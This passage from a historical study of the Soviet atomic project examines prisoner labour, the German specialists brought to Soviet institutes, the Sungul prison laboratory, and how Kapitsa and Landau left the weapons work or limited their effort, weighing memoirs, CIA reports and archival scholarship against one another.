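| Chelyabinsk-40 | End of 1947 | 20,376 |
| Arzamas-16 | End of 1947 | Over 10,000 |
| Combine No. 6, uranium mines | 1950 | 7,210 |
| Sverdlovsk-44, uranium enrichment | 1950–51 | Over 18,000 |
| Krasnoyarsk-26, underground plutonium plant | January 1953 | 27,314 |

These figures add up to about 83,000, though they come from different years and leave out many smaller camps. *Glavpromstroi in the Gulag System*, Tsepkalova's study of the ministry's construction agency, gives a broader count of 140,000 prisoners working on secret construction of every kind on 1 January 1949, including military sites unrelated to the bomb. Even if that number had worked there throughout 1946–53 and been fully replaced every two years, the total would be under 600,000.

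Medvedev's claim about returning forced labourers has a similar problem. He wrote that a little over seven million Soviet citizens came back from Germany and that most went to labour camps, but Tsepkalova puts the whole prisoner population at 2.5 million at its peak in 1950. He probably overstated their numbers, but he was probably right that the project wanted their skills, since the letters from Chelyabinsk-40 show that former captives were common in the construction battalions.

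Tsepkalova argues that the ministry used prisoners less because of their skills than because it could send them anywhere at short notice and did not have to build them the houses, schools and shops that free workers would have expected. At Chelyabinsk-40, the ministry used prisoners' labour to build those things for the operators.

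## German specialists and imprisoned Soviet scientists

The Germans whom the Soviet Union brought east after the war, and the arrested Soviet scientists who worked beside some of them, are the hardest test of whether a state can get creative work from people who cannot leave. This is because guards could see whether the prisoners building Chelyabinsk-40 were digging, but could not see whether a physicist was withholding ideas.

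The Soviet state got useful work from some of the German specialists. One group organised the first large-scale production of uranium metal for the reactors, and another developed a new kind of centrifuge for enriching uranium. Other groups achieved little, but more because of bad equipment, secrecy and quarrels between ministries than because of deliberate idleness.

### How the Germans came

In March 1945 Beria proposed sending teams to Germany to find atomic technology and the people who had created it, and put Zavenyagin in charge. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reconstructs the search from memoirs and declassified papers. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went, when Laboratory No. 2 had fewer than 100 staff, so research in Moscow must have nearly stopped for two months. Khariton, Kikoin and the physicist Lev Artsimovich wore the uniforms of NKVD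 colonels. The teams also took equipment. Beria ordered the first of it sent to a Soviet laboratory on 15 May, less than a week after Germany surrendered, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with his own laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. On 21 May he flew to Moscow, believing he would sign an agreement on a new institute. At the airfield an interpreter asked whether he had brought his children. Ten minutes after he left home, nearly 100 soldiers had arrived at his laboratory and told everyone to pack. They filled about 750 boxes.

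Von Ardenne wrote in his memoirs that he had decided in 1944 to work for the Soviets, together with the chemist Peter Adolf Thiessen and Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who ran a research laboratory at Siemens. The memoirs first appeared in East Germany, where censors would have favored this account. Holloway writes that Hertz worked for the Soviets because he thought he could not compete with American physicists and did not want their charity.

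Nikolaus Riehl had less choice. He was head of research at the Auer company, which had made Germany's uranium metal. He had moved west of Berlin, hoping to meet British or American troops, but Artsimovich and Flerov found him there in mid-May and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions. "The few days lasted for 10 years," he wrote. They kept him in a guarded house for a week and in June flew him to Moscow with his family and some of his staff. Oleynikov thinks Riehl could probably have refused to go with the two men, but he must have known that soldiers would then come for him.

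Others signed contracts. Heinz Pose, a nuclear physicist, accepted an invitation, and in March 1946 an NKVD general took him back to Germany to recruit. Over six months, Pose hired people on two-year contracts. A laboratory assistant named Wolfgang Burkhardt signed for 2,500 roubles a month, over four times the average Soviet wage. Food was scarce in Germany, and the recruits cared greatly about sending food parcels to their relatives. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957), a summary of what the returning specialists told Western interrogators, mentions five-year contracts and says that some people signed under coercion. The terms probably differed between groups.

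The best-known removal took place at 4:15 a.m. on 21 October 1946, when soldiers surrounded houses across the Soviet zone and put the occupants on trains. Most of them worked on rockets, but some were heavy-water specialists from the Leuna chemical works.

The remaining recruits came from prisoner-of-war camps. Officials searched the camps for people with scientific training, and the German heads of the institutes chose among them. Max Steenbeck, a director at Siemens who had led his factory's militia, was in a camp in Poznań when he wrote to the NKVD describing his scientific background. By November 1945 he was at a country house near Moscow, on a diet of cream to make him fit for work. Gernot Zippe, who had a degree from the Radium Institute in Vienna, came from a camp at Krasnogorsk in the summer of 1946.

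The state later offered these prisoners contracts at higher pay. According to the CIA's separate report on von Ardenne's institute, many signed, but others refused because they thought a contract would keep them in the country longer.

The usual estimate is that about 250 German scientists and engineers worked on the Soviet atomic project. The CIA counted about 400 scientists and technicians. Thiessen's son told Oleynikov that almost 300 Germans worked at von Ardenne's institute alone. The larger figures probably include many prisoners of war who worked as technicians and laboratory assistants.

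### Life at the institutes

A department of the NKVD under Zavenyagin ran most of the places where the Germans worked.

| Site | Leading Germans | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Institute A, at Sinop near Sukhumi | Von Ardenne, Thiessen, Steenbeck | Enriching uranium |
| Institute G, at Agudzeri near Sukhumi | Hertz, Heinz Barwich | Enriching uranium |
| Laboratory V, Obninsk | Pose | Reactors |
| Plant 12, Elektrostal | Riehl | Uranium metal |
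| NII-9, Moscow | Max Vollmer | Heavy water |
| Laboratory B, Sungul | Hans Born, Karl Zimmer, later Riehl | Effects of radiation; separating radioactive substances |

The two institutes near Sukhumi, on the subtropical Black Sea coast, occupied former sanatoriums. Von Ardenne recalled that officials had let him choose between Georgia, the Crimea and the Moscow region. Riehl's group was much smaller and worked in a disused munitions factory. It had 14 specialists, or 31 Germans including family members.

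Guards watched the Germans at work and outside it, and at least one accompanied any scientist who left the compound. Obninsk was an exception until 1948, when the authorities built a fence there too. Censors read all letters home, which carried the same Moscow box number wherever the writer lived. With rare exceptions, the Germans could not publish. They could exchange every rouble for two East German marks, so a well-paid specialist who expected to go home had a reason to save.

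The state also limited what the Germans could learn. It often assigned a second, all-Soviet group to the same problem. Results went from the Germans to the Soviet group but seldom the other way.

### What captives could bargain for

In August 1945 Beria summoned the leading Germans one by one. Von Ardenne remembered Beria telling him that his new institute must build the atomic bomb. Von Ardenne realised that anyone who built it would never see Germany again, so he suggested that his institute enrich uranium and the Russians make the bomb. The officials discussed this for half an hour and agreed.

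The story comes from von Ardenne himself, and Beria may have given up very little, because the designers already had the American plans and the state later kept all the Germans out of weapon design for security reasons. But von Ardenne was right about the danger, since specialists who knew less were easier to release.

Hertz bargained over equipment. Officials had sent the contents of his Berlin laboratory to an institute in Kharkov, which they said had priority. He replied angrily that his research would be only as good as his equipment, which meant the physics of 1900. Supplies soon improved. When a large vacuum oven went missing on its way from Germany, Riehl complained to Zavenyagin, who traced it to Siberia by telephone and sent a cargo plane for it. Riehl also got two former colleagues, Born and Zimmer, out of captivity by saying that he needed them, although he had almost no work for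 them.

Scientists who tried to bargain for their freedom did much worse. In 1948 two members of Pose's group at Obninsk, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr Renger, declared a strike. Their two-year contracts had run out and the fence had just gone up. They apparently hoped that the NKVD would find no other use for them and send them home. The authorities imprisoned both for sabotage. Riewe was sentenced to 25 years in the camps and disappeared.

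Some prisoners of war at Sukhumi also refused to work but received lighter punishment. Officials moved them to Sungul, where they still refused, and in 1949 sent them to ordinary camps to await repatriation. Officials did the same with many prisoners who had worked. The state may have been harsher with Riewe because he had signed a contract and knew more, or because a strike by two scientists might have spread.

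### Results, group by group

Riehl's work mattered most for the first bomb, and it won him the 700,000 roubles described earlier. The plutonium reactor needed about 150 tonnes of very pure uranium metal. His group began with the method it had used in Germany, purifying uranium by repeated crystallisation and then heating the oxide with calcium to get metal. The crystallisation was slow, but Riehl read about a faster method that used ether in a Russian translation of the Smyth report, the American government's published account of its bomb project. Two of his chemists had it ready by June 1946. A Soviet scientist then suggested replacing the oxide with uranium tetrafluoride, which gave purer metal. The CIA thought the plant was producing a tonne a month by mid-1946.

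Riehl had already done this job in Germany, and Soviet officials gave him the information he needed and let him attend the First Chief Directorate's scientific councils. His success shows that a captive would apply and improve on what he already knew, but asking him for something new would have been a harder test.

Steenbeck's centrifuge is better evidence of original work. A bomb can use uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is slightly lighter than the common uranium-238. Spinning uranium gas fast in a cylinder separates the two, because the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Soviet researchers had tried this with a steel machine weighing almost a tonne and had given up. Steenbeck worked out the theory for a light cylinder with very thin walls, and Zippe ran the experiments. They began with a tube two metres long and ended with one 25 centimetres long, with a wall 0.15 millimetres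 thick.

On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with the news that the project would close unless it could separate uranium by 1 April. The group worked on two designs at once, and both succeeded on 21 March. In 1950 Steenbeck heard that the big diffusion plant in the Urals could not enrich uranium far enough, and he wrote to Beria proposing to add centrifuges to it. When he got no answer, he wrote again and was called to a meeting, where he asked for contracts that set the date when his people could stop. Zippe received such a contract that November. Steenbeck was probably not just trying to avoid punishment, since he wrote to Beria twice with a new idea, though he may well have hoped to earn his way home.

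Nikolai Sinyov, whose Leningrad engineers took over the centrifuge in 1952, called the German design impractical and credited his own team with the remaining improvements. But Zippe said he had spent two more years working on short centrifuges with Soviet colleagues. A prototype plant opened in 1957, and Oleynikov thinks Steenbeck and Zippe's work shaped later enrichment plants in Europe and Japan.

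Two other groups improved the diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous filters. Lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Finer pores let a plant run at a higher pressure and process more gas, but about a tenth of the pores in the first Soviet filters were too big to separate anything. Thiessen's group covered a fine nickel mesh with nickel powder, baked it and bent it into tubes. Zavenyagin mocked the process as "artisanship" because workers had to spray on the powder by hand. Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist, mixed nickel with clove oil, pressed the paste into tubes and baked them. He died in 1948 and won a Stalin Prize posthumously. Either filter let a plant process 2 to 2.5 times as much gas, if its compressors could withstand the pressure.

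Thiessen, Hertz and Barwich had also visited the failing diffusion plant. Oleynikov dates the visit to October 1948, almost a year before Beria told the plant's managers to prepare for prison. Thiessen and a Soviet colleague proposed treating the inside of the machines with hot fluorine and air to stop the corrosion.

Vollmer's project failed for reasons that had little to do with captivity. He proposed using ammonia to extract heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. When Zavenyagin moved the work to an NKVD institute, Pervukhin, the minister of the chemical industry, was so angry that he banned the plant from all his ministry's sites. Zavenyagin put it in the Arctic instead, at the Norilsk nickel works, which he used to manage. The only affordable ammonia there was a dirty by-product of making coke, and when the plant started in 1952 it filled with foam. It never ran well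 and closed in 1962. The production reactors used graphite in any case, and Vollmer received no award.

Von Ardenne's project competed with Artsimovich's and lost. Both men tried to separate lighter from heavier uranium atoms with a large magnet, which bends their paths by different amounts. According to the CIA, a Soviet specialist named Vekshinsky knew that the Germans' magnet in Leningrad was badly adjusted but did not tell them, because most Soviet scientists were trying to discredit the Germans' work. He borrowed a German component, tried it in his own magnet and got good results. The Germans also could not use the Leningrad libraries, so they repeated work others had already done. When officials blamed the Germans for failing, Artsimovich revealed what Vekshinsky had done and protested.

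This account comes from the Germans, who had an obvious reason to blame someone else. Some of them also thought von Ardenne was a charlatan whose main talent was organising other people's work. But if the story about the magnet is true, the state lost months of research because it had turned captive and free scientists into rivals. Pose's group got on better with its Soviet colleagues, but it spent years on a reactor that used beryllium before finding that beryllium absorbs about as many neutrons as it releases.

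### Cooling off and going home

By the early 1950s Soviet scientists could do most of this work without the Germans, but the state delayed the Germans' return because they knew too much. In the autumn of 1952 it gathered most of them at Sukhumi, took them off secret work and let them publish. The first group returned to Germany in March 1955, after a "cooling-off" period of about two and a half years. Prisoners of war waited in camps and did routine factory work.

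British and American intelligence had been preparing for the German scientists' return since the late 1940s. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how analysts followed the scientists through hundreds of intercepted letters. Censors had removed the place names but left in many remarks about the weather. British analysts compared these remarks with weather charts, and one man's description of his journey with railway timetables, and worked out that Born's group was within 20 miles of Kyshtym, near the plutonium plant.

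After the Germans returned, Western agents tried to persuade them to defect. Hertz, von Ardenne, Vollmer, Steenbeck and Pose refused, but many of their subordinates defected. Riehl left as soon as he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. Von Ardenne, who stayed, had been able to spend his on land for a private institute in East Germany. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, describes the case of Barwich, who had promised the Soviets to keep quiet. When he became tense at a dinner with American experts in 1957, the guests changed the subject. He defected in 1964.

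The returnees explained the uranium process at Elektrostal and the diffusion filters, and helped to locate the enrichment plant that German visitors had known only as "Kefirstadt", after the sour milk they drank there. Their interrogators also noticed that the Germans' equations matched wartime papers by Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy in the American project, so Soviet officials had evidently shared some stolen material with them. Lowenhaupt writes that analysts could not have understood later spy-plane photographs of the uranium plants without the Germans' help.

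The delay was therefore a poor safeguard. Zippe had stopped working on centrifuges only in about 1954. In 1957 he attended a centrifuge conference in the West, realised that his group had been ahead of everyone there, and applied for a patent. American scientists then raised money to bring him to the University of Virginia to repeat the experiments.

### How much time did the Germans save?

Oleynikov concludes that "German resources" saved the Soviet Union up to five years. In its summary, the CIA says that the Germans greatly accelerated Soviet work on nuclear energy, but its only estimate of time saved is 6 to 12 months, for the production of uranium metal in 1946.

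The two figures measure different things. Oleynikov counts everything the Soviets took from Germany, including instruments, electronic parts and, above all, uranium. The search teams found about 300 tonnes of uranium compounds, enough to supply both the first research reactor and the first plutonium reactor initially. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the uranium alone saved a year. Oleynikov also seems to measure the saving against an American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would need ten years. This baseline is weak because the forecasters knew little about the project and may have overestimated the time needed.

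The CIA's estimate is more useful for judging the contribution of captive people rather than captured ore, but its analysts relied on returnees who had seen only parts of the programme. They credited Vollmer's plant at Norilsk, which was a failure, with a large increase in heavy-water production, and dismissed Steenbeck's work as the vigorous investigation of one possible method. They were more convincing in arguing that the Germans helped indirectly, because their work on uranium gave Soviet scientists more time for the bomb itself. Neither source shows how long Soviet chemists would have needed with the German ore and documents but without Riehl.

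### Laboratory B at Sungul

The Soviet scientists at Laboratory B had already been sentenced to prison, whereas most of the Germans had been free before 1945 and hoped to be free again. HandWiki's *Laboratory B in Sungul'* (2022) describes Laboratory B as a sharashka, or prison laboratory, that operated from 1946 to 1955. It occupied another former sanatorium on a lake peninsula in the Urals, about 20 miles from Chelyabinsk-40.

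Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, a geneticist, was the Sungul laboratory's first scientific director and later led its work on radiation biology. He had spent nearly 20 years at a research institute in Berlin when Soviet troops arrested him there in September 1945. Officials later transferred him to Sungul from a labour camp in Kazakhstan. His staff included other sentenced scientists, hired Soviet workers and Germans on contracts. The laboratory had almost 300 employees at its peak, but only about 15 German employees in the early 1950s.

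According to the CIA's report on Sungul, the institute began with very little equipment, and its buildings were still unfinished in early 1948, when managers invented simple projects to keep people busy. Conditions later improved. The scientists could read most of the relevant Western journals, and people who handled radioactive material got extra milk, regular blood tests and two more weeks of holiday. They still had no proper shielded laboratories. The Germans handled the material carefully, but many of their Soviet colleagues ignored the precautions, and some suffered burns.

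For a time, Timofeev-Ressovsky was free, as few biologists outside the laboratory were, to use classical genetics to study how radiation affects heredity. He continued this work in the months after August 1948, when geneticists elsewhere were losing their jobs. In the winter of 1949–50, the laboratory's political director, Colonel Uralets, stopped all genetic research after criticism of Timofeev-Ressovsky's work. One researcher, Nikolai Luchnik, continued his experiments on plants by describing them as a study of radiation's effects on cells.

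Returning Germans told the CIA that Timofeev-Ressovsky seemed defeated and cared little about his work. But he was serving a long prison sentence and the authorities had banned his field, so he might have seemed defeated however much he cared. Sergei Voznesensky, who ran the chemistry section, worked hard but in their view achieved little.

Laboratory B won no Stalin Prizes, but its chemists developed the first Soviet methods for extracting substances such as strontium-90 and caesium-137 from the plutonium plant's radioactive waste. The CIA thought that its biologists had probably helped to start a larger Soviet programme on radiation and health. This is a modest record for seven or eight years, but it is weak evidence of what prisoners could do, because the NKVD neglected the laboratory. Oleynikov thinks the laboratory's purpose was mainly to find useful work for people the NKVD already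 had under its control.

Yuri Krutkov, a theoretical physicist and former convict, joined Hertz's institute at the end of 1945. There he worked with Hertz and Barwich on an urgent problem, developing a theory of how to keep thousands of diffusion machines working together without the flow of gas reversing. In 1951 the three shared a Stalin Prize of 100,000 roubles, of which the two Germans got 40,000 each and Krutkov got 20,000.

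### Were prison laboratories productive?

The Soviet Union was using prison laboratories long before its atomic project. Siddiqi's *Scientists and Specialists in the Gulag* (Kritika, 2015) places them in the broader history of how the state treated its specialists. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, a popular account, explains that the Bolsheviks distrusted engineers trained before the revolution but needed their experience, so they accused these engineers of sabotage and put them to work under guard.

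That history makes the output of these laboratories hard to interpret. The state chose the inmates for their proven ability, and many would probably have done as much or more if they had been free. The atomic institutes selected people the same way. Riehl had run uranium production, Hertz had separated isotopes in 1932, and recruiters picked technicians out of the camps by their qualifications. Managers could also get rid of people who refused to work. The captives who remained were therefore more able and more willing to work than captives in general, and their results are not good evidence of what a state would get by locking up scientists at random.

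Fear of the camps surely helped to keep people working. Steenbeck and Zippe had both lived in one, and according to Steenbeck the prisoners of war who returned to the camps after their work at Sinop were treated fairly roughly. A place in a laboratory gave a prisoner better food, warmth and interesting problems, so he hardly needed a further threat. But all the groups lived under guard, so fear does not explain why some succeeded and others failed. Access to information, decent equipment and a problem that somebody in Moscow wanted solved explain this better.

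Captivity could also damage the research. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag (2016)*, a study of declassified camp archives, argues that the camps distorted medical science because imprisoned researchers had to produce findings that suited their administrators. Uralets's ban on genetics at Sungul had a similar effect. The uranium engineers were in less danger of this because they could measure whether a centrifuge had enriched a sample in uranium-235, regardless of what result they or their supervisors wanted.

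## Kapitsa and Landau: leaving the project and holding back effort

Some of the Soviet Union's own leading physicists also disliked working for Beria. Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to say so, left the project after four months and lost his institute the following summer. Lev Landau stayed, but according to a secret police report he was determined to do as little as possible. His group still did some of the most important calculations for the first bombs, and the state decorated him for them.

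### Kapitsa's two letters

Kapitsa had already worked under compulsion. After 13 years in Cambridge with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, he visited home in 1934, and that autumn the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning. They built him the Institute of Physical Problems in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment, but he lost two years of research. David Holloway (1990), in The New York Review of Books, quotes a 1936 complaint to a deputy premier in which Kapitsa compared the government to someone who had taken a neighbour's violin and was using it to hammer nails into a wall. By 1945 he was in favour. He ran a government agency that produced oxygen for industry by a method he had invented, and that spring he became a Hero of Socialist Labour.

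Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria began over oxygen production. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) traces it to M. K. Sukov, whose agency the government was about to merge into Kapitsa's. In August 1945 Sukov wrote to Stalin that Kapitsa behaved like a monopolist and obstructed every design but his own. Beria quoted the letter at a government meeting and proposed making Sukov Kapitsa's deputy. Kapitsa appealed to Malenkov, who would not intervene, and then to Stalin.

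In his letter of 3 October, Kapitsa complained of Beria's rudeness and said it was time for men like Beria to learn respect for scientists. Emperors once had a patriarch beside them, he wrote, and sooner or later the state would have to give scientists that rank, or they would not always serve it with enthusiasm. Capitalist America could buy such people, but the Soviet Union could not. (Less than six months later, the government tried to buy them with its price list for discoveries.) He asked to leave both the atomic project and the oxygen agency, but Stalin did not reply.

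Kapitsa wrote again on 25 November, this time about the bomb. He thought the committee was copying the American route too uncritically. The country was short of materials and specialists, so it needed a cheaper and quicker route. He wanted a two-year plan and a single commander, advised by a small council, who would concentrate all efforts in one direction. He thought the government should choose leaders for their accomplishments rather than their promises, and that administrators' orders should require a scientist's signature, much as political commissars had once countersigned orders in the army. Beria held the conductor's baton, he wrote, but could not read the score. In a postscript, he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter.

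These proposals went against the way the project worked. Kurchatov was developing several methods of making bomb material at once, and managers often gave the same task to two groups. Kapitsa thought this was wasteful. Stalin evidently disagreed, because two months later he told Kurchatov that there was no need to look for the cheapest methods. Nobody tried Kapitsa's approach, so the project's success in 1949 does not prove him wrong. But the uranium enrichment plant was still failing when the plutonium bomb was ready, and a single commander who had chosen only enrichment would have had no bomb that year.

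In December 1945 Stalin released Kapitsa from the Special Committee and its Technical Council. He kept the oxygen agency and his institute.

### Did he object to the bomb, to Beria or to his own lack of power?

Kapitsa's letters do not support the belief, held by many people in the West, that he refused to build the bomb on moral grounds. He could hardly have told Stalin that the bomb was immoral, so his silence about this means little, but he also offered advice on how to build it faster, which he had no need to do. Later, while in disgrace, he tried to interest the leadership in directed energy beams for use against aircraft and missiles. Holloway connects the Western belief with a rumour spread by Beria that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb.

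People close to Kapitsa emphasised his clash with Beria. Pavel Rubinin, Kapitsa's assistant from 1955 and the editor of his letters, told Kalinina (1992) in the interview *Pavel Rubinin (Peter Kapitza's assistant), 1992* that Kapitsa was too independent, and cared too much about how the state treated scientists, to work under a man like Beria. Kapitsa's son called the two men rivals in the PBS interview *Sergei Kapitsa*. Holloway thinks Kapitsa objected both to Beria's heavy-handed management and to the policy of copying the Americans.

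Kozhevnikov goes further and suggests that Kapitsa wanted more power over the project, and may have meant his resignation as a threat. Kapitsa complained in the second letter that he felt responsible for everything but had "no power to do things my way". His remark about choosing leaders for their achievements repeated a common criticism of Kurchatov, whom few had considered a top physicist before his appointment. Kapitsa had used similar pressure before, writing to Molotov and Stalin in 1942 and 1943 about the slow production of his oxygen machines until the government gave him his own agency. He now told Stalin that industry had built the machines only because he was in charge.

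This is the most convincing explanation, though Kapitsa must have been ready for Stalin to accept his resignation, since he asked twice, the second time "very insistently". It is also compatible with the other explanations. Beria held the authority that Kapitsa thought a scientist should have, so a complaint about how the project was organised was bound to be a complaint about Beria.

### How Kapitsa lost his institute

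Stalin wrote to Kapitsa only once, on 4 April 1946. The letter was mostly about a book on Russian engineers, but Stalin also said that he had received all Kapitsa's letters, found much to learn in them and was thinking of meeting him. Rubinin believes that the prospect of this meeting made Beria act.

Kapitsa had just asked for a commission to examine his newest oxygen machine. The commission reported on 23 April that the machine had only a few slight defects. In May the government told it to review everything the oxygen agency had done with his invention, and added two ministers and three engineers whom Kapitsa recognised as his scientific opponents. The enlarged commission met without him and concluded in June that German machines were much more economical. On 17 August the Council of Ministers dismissed him from his institute, and he also lost control of the oxygen agency. Sukov took over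 the agency, and the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov became director of the institute.

The official reason for Kapitsa's dismissal was his oxygen work, which was probably a pretext. Industry later used his method widely, in the Soviet Union and abroad, and in 1958 the government formally withdrew the commission's report. But his dismissal is poor evidence of what happened to people who simply left the atomic project. It came eight months after his release from the project, and in the meantime he had made an enemy of one of the most powerful men in the country and kept control of an agency that a rival wanted. Less eminent people who avoided atomic work without insulting anyone were often not punished at all. Kozhevnikov notes that the evidence for Beria's part in Kapitsa's dismissal is circumstantial.

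Kapitsa moved to his dacha outside Moscow because his home in the city stood on the institute's land. He set up a small laboratory there and did experiments that needed little equipment. Rubinin said that Kapitsa lived in constant danger of arrest or an arranged accident in those years. Kapitsa held professorships at Moscow University for most of the time until January 1950, so Rubinin's claim that he never left the dacha cannot be quite right. He lost the last professorship officially for teaching too little, but apparently for staying away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. His son Sergei, who worked on high-speed aerodynamics, recalled that he had to change fields and start a second thesis, on magnetism, because of the pressure on his father.

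Some officials quietly helped Kapitsa. Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, carried out the order to dismiss him, but a year later privately asked the director of another institute to give Kapitsa a post.

Less than four weeks after Beria's arrest in 1953, Kapitsa wrote to Malenkov asking for his old position back. That August the Academy gave his home laboratory official status, and in January 1955 he became director of his institute again. Although he had left the Special Committee a decade before, he still could not travel to the West, and he did not visit Western Europe until 1965. Nikita Khrushchev explains in *Troubles with Intellectuals*, an extract from his memoirs published in Time, that the leadership feared Kapitsa might let slip to his foreign friends how few atomic weapons the country had. He concedes that Stalin was perhaps "still belching inside me".

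### Did Stalin forbid Beria to arrest him?

Holloway writes that Beria asked for permission to arrest Kapitsa and that Stalin refused, saying he would remove Kapitsa himself but Beria must not touch him. Rubinin explained in 1992 that the story came from Kapitsa. According to Kapitsa, a General Khrulev had said he was in the room when Beria and Stalin discussed the arrest. Neither Rubinin nor Holloway cites a document.

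The story may well be true, but it is hearsay. Kapitsa lost his posts but not his freedom, which fits the story but would fit equally well if Beria had never asked to arrest him. In Kalinina's interview, Rubinin himself called Kapitsa's survival "a puzzle". In the story, Stalin spares Kapitsa because he is too famous in the West. Rubinin thought Stalin may also have liked Kapitsa's letters, which is plausible, since Malenkov told Kapitsa in 1950 that Stalin read even the ones addressed to Malenkov. Holloway suggests that Stalin wanted to show Beria who was in charge.

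### What Landau did for the bombs

Landau owed his freedom to Kapitsa, who had brought him to the Institute of Physical Problems in 1937. The NKVD arrested Landau the next spring. *The discovery of superfluidity*, a history of research on liquid helium, mentions the accusation that he had helped to write a leaflet against the regime. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin on the day of the arrest. He admitted that Landau was a bully and a tease who had made many enemies, but said that losing him would be a serious blow to Soviet science. A year later he told Molotov that he needed Landau to explain some strange results with liquid helium, and asked that Landau at least be allowed to work in prison. The NKVD had Kapitsa vouch for Landau in a letter to Beria and then released him. The state did not clear Landau's name until 1987, so he did all his work on the bomb with the old case still against him. From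 August 1946 Kapitsa, his guarantor, was also in disgrace.

Landau's first contribution was to reactor theory. Ioffe (2012), in *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory*, recalls that Landau headed the theory group at Laboratory No. 3, Alikhanov's reactor laboratory in Moscow, in the first half of 1946. The behaviour of a reactor with separate pieces of uranium set in graphite or heavy water is hard to calculate, because neutrons behave differently inside and outside the metal. Landau suggested describing each piece by one constant, η, equal to the flux of slow neutrons at its surface divided by the density of neutrons there. A designer who knew η could work out how an array of pieces behaved without analysing the inside of each one again. Other theorists built the theory of such reactors on this suggestion.

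Landau's group then did calculations for the 1949 bomb, for which he received the Order of Lenin and his second-degree Stalin Prize. Its work on Sakharov's layered hydrogen bomb was more original. The biography *The World of Andrei Sakharov*, quoted at length in *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019), explains that the old methods would have taken years, but the project had only months. The group had no electronic computer, so it had to find a new method that people could use by hand.

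The method divided space and time into a grid and calculated the explosion step by step, so a small error at one step could grow at every later one. An error that grows by a tenth at each step is about 190 million times larger after 200 steps, and the result then no longer describes a real explosion, even if people do the arithmetic carefully. Landau's group recognised this problem and solved it. A second group under the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov, which the project had set up as a backup, denied that the problem existed.

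Beria could not wait for the two groups to settle this through ordinary scientific debate. The mathematician Mstislav Keldysh chaired a meeting that lasted several days. General Pavlov of the First Chief Directorate then relied on Keldysh's opinion in ruling that Landau's group was right, and Tikhonov's group changed its method. After the hydrogen bomb test, Landau became a Hero of Socialist Labour and received a first-degree Stalin Prize.

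Sakharov's biographer infers the size of Landau's contribution partly from these honours, which is a little circular. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Kiselev, 2008) is better evidence because it uses the First Chief Directorate's own papers. It also concludes that Landau made important contributions to reactor theory and to the calculations behind the first atomic and hydrogen bombs.

### What the police wrote about him

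The case that Landau held back comes mainly from *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957), a report the KGB sent to the Communist Party's Central Committee that December. The KGB used microphones and informers among Landau's acquaintances, and it had reason to pick out his most hostile remarks. The report also contains at least one mistake, dating his arrest to 1939. The English version is less reliable still, because nobody has verified the translation, the copy is hard to read, and an editor rewrote some of the wording. The dated conversations that the KGB clearly recorded by microphone are from 1956 and 1957, while the remarks about the bomb are earlier and seem to come from informers.

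According to the KGB's summary in the report, Landau had resolved in 1952 to do as little as possible on an important task for the nuclear weapons programme. The words the KGB attributes to Landau are slightly different. He said that a reasonable person should stay as far as he could from practical work of this kind and try not to enter "into the heart of nuclear affairs", but that anyone refusing must do so very carefully.

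In January 1953 Landau told a close friend that he had been reduced to "an educated slave", and that this determined everything. He said that without "Clause 5", the ethnicity entry in Soviet identity papers, he would do only pure science, in which he was falling behind. Landau was Jewish, and that month the newspapers accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders. In the translation he says that classified work gave him "some influence", by which he probably meant protection.

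Ioffe, who was also Jewish, describes something similar without relying on the police. In the autumn of 1952 his supervisor, Isaak Pomeranchuk, told him and a Russian colleague to prepare their doctoral theses. Pomeranchuk said the Russian's thesis could be declassified but Ioffe's had to be secret. Only the scientific council of Kurchatov's institute could approve secret theses, and Ioffe implies that he was safer there from the growing antisemitism. The Independent's *Obituary* of Khariton quotes Landau's later joke that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence.

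The KGB also wrote that Landau carried out the tasks he received "in good faith". This seems to contradict his resolve to do as little as possible, especially since his group was developing its new method in 1951 and 1952. Both could be true if he did his assigned calculations properly but avoided taking on anything more. Sakharov invented a new kind of bomb after two months in a group he had not chosen to join. Landau may have had such ideas and kept them to himself, or never thought about the problem long enough to have any. He may also have exaggerated his reluctance to friends who disliked the regime.

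### Landau's withdrawal

In March 1955 Zavenyagin, by then the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, called in Landau and Ginzburg to discuss secret work. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for him. An informer reported that the minister was polite and friendly, and that Landau quickly persuaded those present that he should not take part. Landau felt he could not refuse an offer to discuss such questions occasionally, but told the informer, "In reality, of course, there will be no talks."

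Landau had less to fear because Stalin and Beria were dead, and the project needed him less because the country had tested its hydrogen bomb. It is impossible to say which mattered more. He kept visiting Laboratory No. 3 every week until 1958, but that laboratory also did a lot of open physics.

His friend Pomeranchuk had found another way out four years earlier. In 1951 the government sent him to Arzamas-16 for a long stay, although he wanted to work on new developments in quantum theory. Zeldovich's group there was calculating whether the "pipe", the older hydrogen bomb design, would produce more energy than it lost. Part of the calculation could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or even 2. Pomeranchuk offered to reduce the error to 10 per cent if he could do the work in Moscow, where he had a strong group of mathematicians, and the authorities agreed. His group found that the pipe would lose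 1.2 units of energy for every unit it released, so it could not work.

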